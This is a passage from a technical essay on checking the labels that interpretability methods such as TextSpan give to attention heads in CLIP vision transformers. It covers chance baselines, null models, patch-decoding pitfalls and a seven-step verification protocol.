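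Looking only at a head's highest-scoring images is a weaker test, because it rarely exposes a label that is too broad. If the top images all show triangles, for example, the label "shapes" fits them too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows this problem in single neurons of ResNet-18, an older kind of image classifier. The paper corrupts a concept's labels, by removing correct ones or adding wrong ones, and checks whether the explanation's score falls. Recall, which here means the share of a neuron's active images that show the concept, never fell when wrong labels were added. Precision did not fall in about half the cases where correct labels were removed. The correlation between the neuron's activity and the concept, taken over all the images, fell in at least 99 per cent of cases in both tests. A head's label should be tested in the same way, with images from the whole range of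 the head's output.

### How often chance produces a theme

A simple calculation shows how easily three phrases out of five can agree. Assume that 30 per cent of the pool concerns places and that the five picks are independent. The probability of exactly k place phrases is then

P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k phrases out of five. The probability of three or more is 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002, or about 16 per cent. Among 64 heads, about 10 would get such a list by luck. All five phrases would match only 0.24 per cent of the time.

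The 30 per cent is an assumption, not a count of the real pool, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of pool about places | Three or more of five | Heads out of 64 | All five | Heads out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.0006 |
| 20% | 5.8% | 3.7 | 0.03% | 0.02 |
| 30% | 16.3% | 10.4 | 0.24% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 31.7% | 20.3 | 1.0% | 0.7 |

In practice the odds of a false theme are higher, because nobody fixes the theme in advance. If the pool is divided equally among five themes, the chance that at least three phrases share a theme is 5 × 5.8, or 29 per cent, which is about 18 heads out of 64. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* uses the same cut-off of three phrases for its association score and counts 36 heads in the LAION ViT-L. On these assumptions, chance alone would produce about half that number.

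Luck is a poor explanation for lists in which all five phrases match. With five equal themes, it would produce only 0.1 such lists among 64 heads, but the catalogue for the LAION ViT-L has about 20. In the same catalogue, lists with exactly three place names are fairly common (L20.H0, L20.H1, L20.H8, L21.H3 and L21.H14 all have one), no list has exactly four, and four lists have five. By luck alone, lists with four should outnumber lists with five by more than ten to one. I would therefore discount most labels that rest on three phrases, but not the four geolocation heads.

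This is only an illustration, because TextSpan's picks aren't independent. After choosing a phrase, TextSpan removes its direction, which makes close synonyms less likely to follow and should reduce agreement. But phrases such as "Photo taken in…" share grammar and subject, so their vectors probably cluster, and TextSpan could pick several of them for a head that happened to vary along that cluster. I don't know which effect is larger, and finding out would require running the algorithm on heads that have no role.

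### Heads chosen for display

The main table in Gandelsman and colleagues' paper shows nine heads, and a reader who saw only those would greatly overestimate how common clear themes are. The appendix corrects this by listing all 64 heads.

*When Geometry Aligns* (2026) studies how geometric changes to a network's internal states affect the network. Its attention maps for vision transformers show only Head 0 of the chosen layer. The stated reason is that this head had compact, interpretable patterns in a preliminary inspection. The paper's method doesn't depend on this choice, but the maps can't show how a typical head behaves. Showing every head, or a random sample, avoids this problem.

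### Why a head may have no clear role

A head with a mixed list may still be specialised. Gandelsman and colleagues give three possible explanations for such a list: the head has no coherent property, the pool lacks the right descriptions, or the head shares a role with other heads. Missing descriptions are the easiest to test. The researcher looks at images from both ends of the head's main directions, writes down what they seem to share, and adds phrases for it to the pool. If missing descriptions were the cause, a new run should produce a coherent list that explains more variance than the old one. The new list should also predict the head's output on fresh images, since the added phrases were written to fit the first set.

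Finding a joint role requires adding the outputs of several heads and describing the sum. If two heads share a role, their sum should have a clear theme that neither has alone, and removing both should damage the model's handling of that theme. The difficulty is that 64 heads form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. With five equal themes and independent picks, about three of the pairs would get a perfect list by luck, so a researcher who searched all the pairs and reported the best would almost certainly find an apparent joint role even if none existed.

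No experiment can directly show that a head has no coherent property, because a different pool of phrases or images, or a different partner head, might reveal one. The conclusion becomes reasonable when the head's list stays mixed with new phrases and new images, summing its output with those of other heads does no better than summing randomly rotated outputs, and removing the head has no distinctive effect. Even then, the head may not be meaningless, because it could contain a mix of several clean directions.

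### Null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, linked some of the salmon's brain activity to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs the same kind of control, which means running the whole method on a system known to lack the mechanism being studied. The paper did this with BERT, a language model, using random weights. A simple classifier could still predict from the model's internal states, with better than trivial accuracy, whether a film review was positive.

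*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic explanations by training sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described what activated each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted the feature's activity. In many settings, descriptions for the random models scored nearly as well as those for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. A control that replaced the input words with fresh noise scored close to chance.

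Features in random models tended to respond to a single word or a few particular words, while those in trained models became more abstract in later layers. The explanations may therefore have been accurate, but they described structure that was already in the text and that a random network had preserved.

A head in an untrained vision transformer could easily look like a colour specialist. The model still receives the pixels, so its heads' outputs should vary with overall colour and brightness, and the nearest neighbours that such a head finds for a picture might well match it in colour. A trained head should therefore count as a colour specialist only if it matches colours better than untrained heads do. Claims that a head specialises in geolocation are probably much safer, because nothing as simple as average colour identifies a country.

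For TextSpan, a researcher could choose among several null models, which answer different questions:

- Shuffle the wording among the phrase vectors. Every list then becomes a random draw from the pool, so this amounts to the chance calculation with the pool's real shares.
- Apply one random rotation of the shared image-text space to all of a head's outputs. The head keeps the same number of directions with the same strengths, but they no longer have any special relation to the text.
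- Replace one head's value-output matrix with random numbers of the same scale, and leave the rest of the model alone. This tests whether the head's own weights select the concept or whether any mixture of the same tokens would give a similar list.
- Run everything on an untrained network.

Shuffling the order of the images would achieve nothing, because the variance along a phrase is the same in any order.

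Shuffled word labels are also a weak baseline. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measured how similarly different image encoders arrange a set of words, and compared each result with 1,000 shuffles of the labels. The similarity was always higher than in any of the shuffles, even in comparisons that involved an untrained vision transformer. Exceeding the shuffles therefore didn't show that a model had learned anything from training. The paper also marks which trained models clearly exceed the untrained one.

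Nobody seems to have published any of these four tests for the labels of CLIP's heads. Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan with a pool of random vectors, but they used it to compare classification accuracy. Random vectors have no words attached, so that test can't show how often a meaningless head gets a coherent list. About 20 of the 64 real heads get perfect lists. If rotated heads got them as often, the lists would be no evidence of coherence. I expect the rate for rotated heads to be much lower, and checking would take an afternoon.

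Consistency scores need a baseline too. *FaCT* (2025) measures whether a concept looks the same across images and subtracts the score of a random concept. For CCS, one could give ChatGPT and the judges lists of five phrases drawn at random from the pool, then subtract the average score of those lists. The judges accepted two-thirds of the phrases in the real lists, but without this baseline we can't tell how that compares with random lists.

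*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-sample test as evidence that a single attention head in a vision transformer has a role specific to some property. Such a test checks whether the head responds equally to images with and without the property. The method can also supplement a small set of real images with artificial ones, while limiting the error rate if the artificial ones are poor. But a difference in response is weak evidence of specialisation. Images of animals differ from images of vehicles in colour, texture and background, so a head that responded to any of these would probably pass a test for animals, given enough images.

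### A warning from patch decoding

A related method analyses patches instead of heads. It takes a patch's vector near the end of the network, treats it as the final class token, and measures its similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Researchers often expect the patches that show the cat to score highest. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tests this expectation on dozens of trained vision transformers, using photographs with outlined objects.

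For most classifiers, the object scored higher than the background in over 90 per cent of images, as expected. For CLIP and its relatives, the background usually scored higher. The object scored higher in at most 22.5 per cent of images for any of these models, and in only 2.8 and 3.4 per cent for OpenCLIP's two ViT-L models trained on the LAION-2B dataset. The background also usually scored higher for some classifiers, although they classified images accurately. In experiments with small models and artificial images, changing only the random seed could switch a model from one pattern to the other.

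Schaffer and colleagues also proved, using a toy transformer with one attention layer, that the training objective needn't favour either pattern. A number α scales the model's value matrix. For every α that is positive or at most −1, suitable weights make the model give exactly the same, optimal answers. The patch map is the right way round on average when α is positive and inverted when α is −1 or below. The difference between object and background in the map shrinks towards zero as α moves further from zero in either direction.

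Their main experiments don't test heads. TextSpan is less exposed to this problem because it describes a head's direct contribution, which is part of the sum that produces CLIP's similarity score. A patch's own final vector never enters that score, so training doesn't directly push it to be readable. This fits the finding in *TraceCLIP* that head contributions locate named objects far better than the patches' own vectors do.

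But a weaker version of the argument does apply to heads, because training constrains only their sum. Suppose head A writes a and head B writes b. If the weights allow it, another model could have A write a + d and B write b − d, where d changes with the colours in the image. Both models would produce the same image vectors and have the same loss, but A would look like a colour head in the second model. Removing A alone would also disturb that model's handling of colour, because nothing would cancel B's −d. Removing A and B together would have the same effect in both models.

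A head that looks interpretable therefore needs to be verified in each model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general problem as one of identifiability: if several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, more data of the same kind won't show which is right. A different experiment, such as removing the two heads together, might.

### A protocol for checking a label

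The order below puts the cheap checks first, so that a weak label fails before anyone spends time on removal experiments.

1. **Second pool.** Rerun TextSpan with phrases from another source and a similar pool size. Drop the label if the theme disappears although the new pool covers it.
2. **Second image set.** Use pictures with a different mix of subjects, including some in which the concept appears without its usual companions, such as blue cars and grey seas.
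3. **Explained variance.** Report the share that the listed phrases explain, along with the shares for the same number of principal components and of random directions.
4. **Null model.** Repeat the whole procedure, including the labelling, on randomly rotated copies of the head's output. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. That is enough for one head chosen in advance. Someone who tests all 64 heads and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests needs at least 1,279 copies of each.
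5. **Held-out images.** Fix the label, then test it on new photographs that people have labelled for the concept and for its likeliest rivals. Measure the correlation over all the photographs, not just the top few.
6. **Matched removal.** Remove the head, together with any suspected duplicates, and compare the damage with that from at least 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. A single random set, like the one Liu and colleagues used for each difficulty level in their test of Gemma-3, can't show how much the results vary.
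7. **Unrelated task.** Measure the same removals on a task of similar difficulty that shouldn't need the concept.
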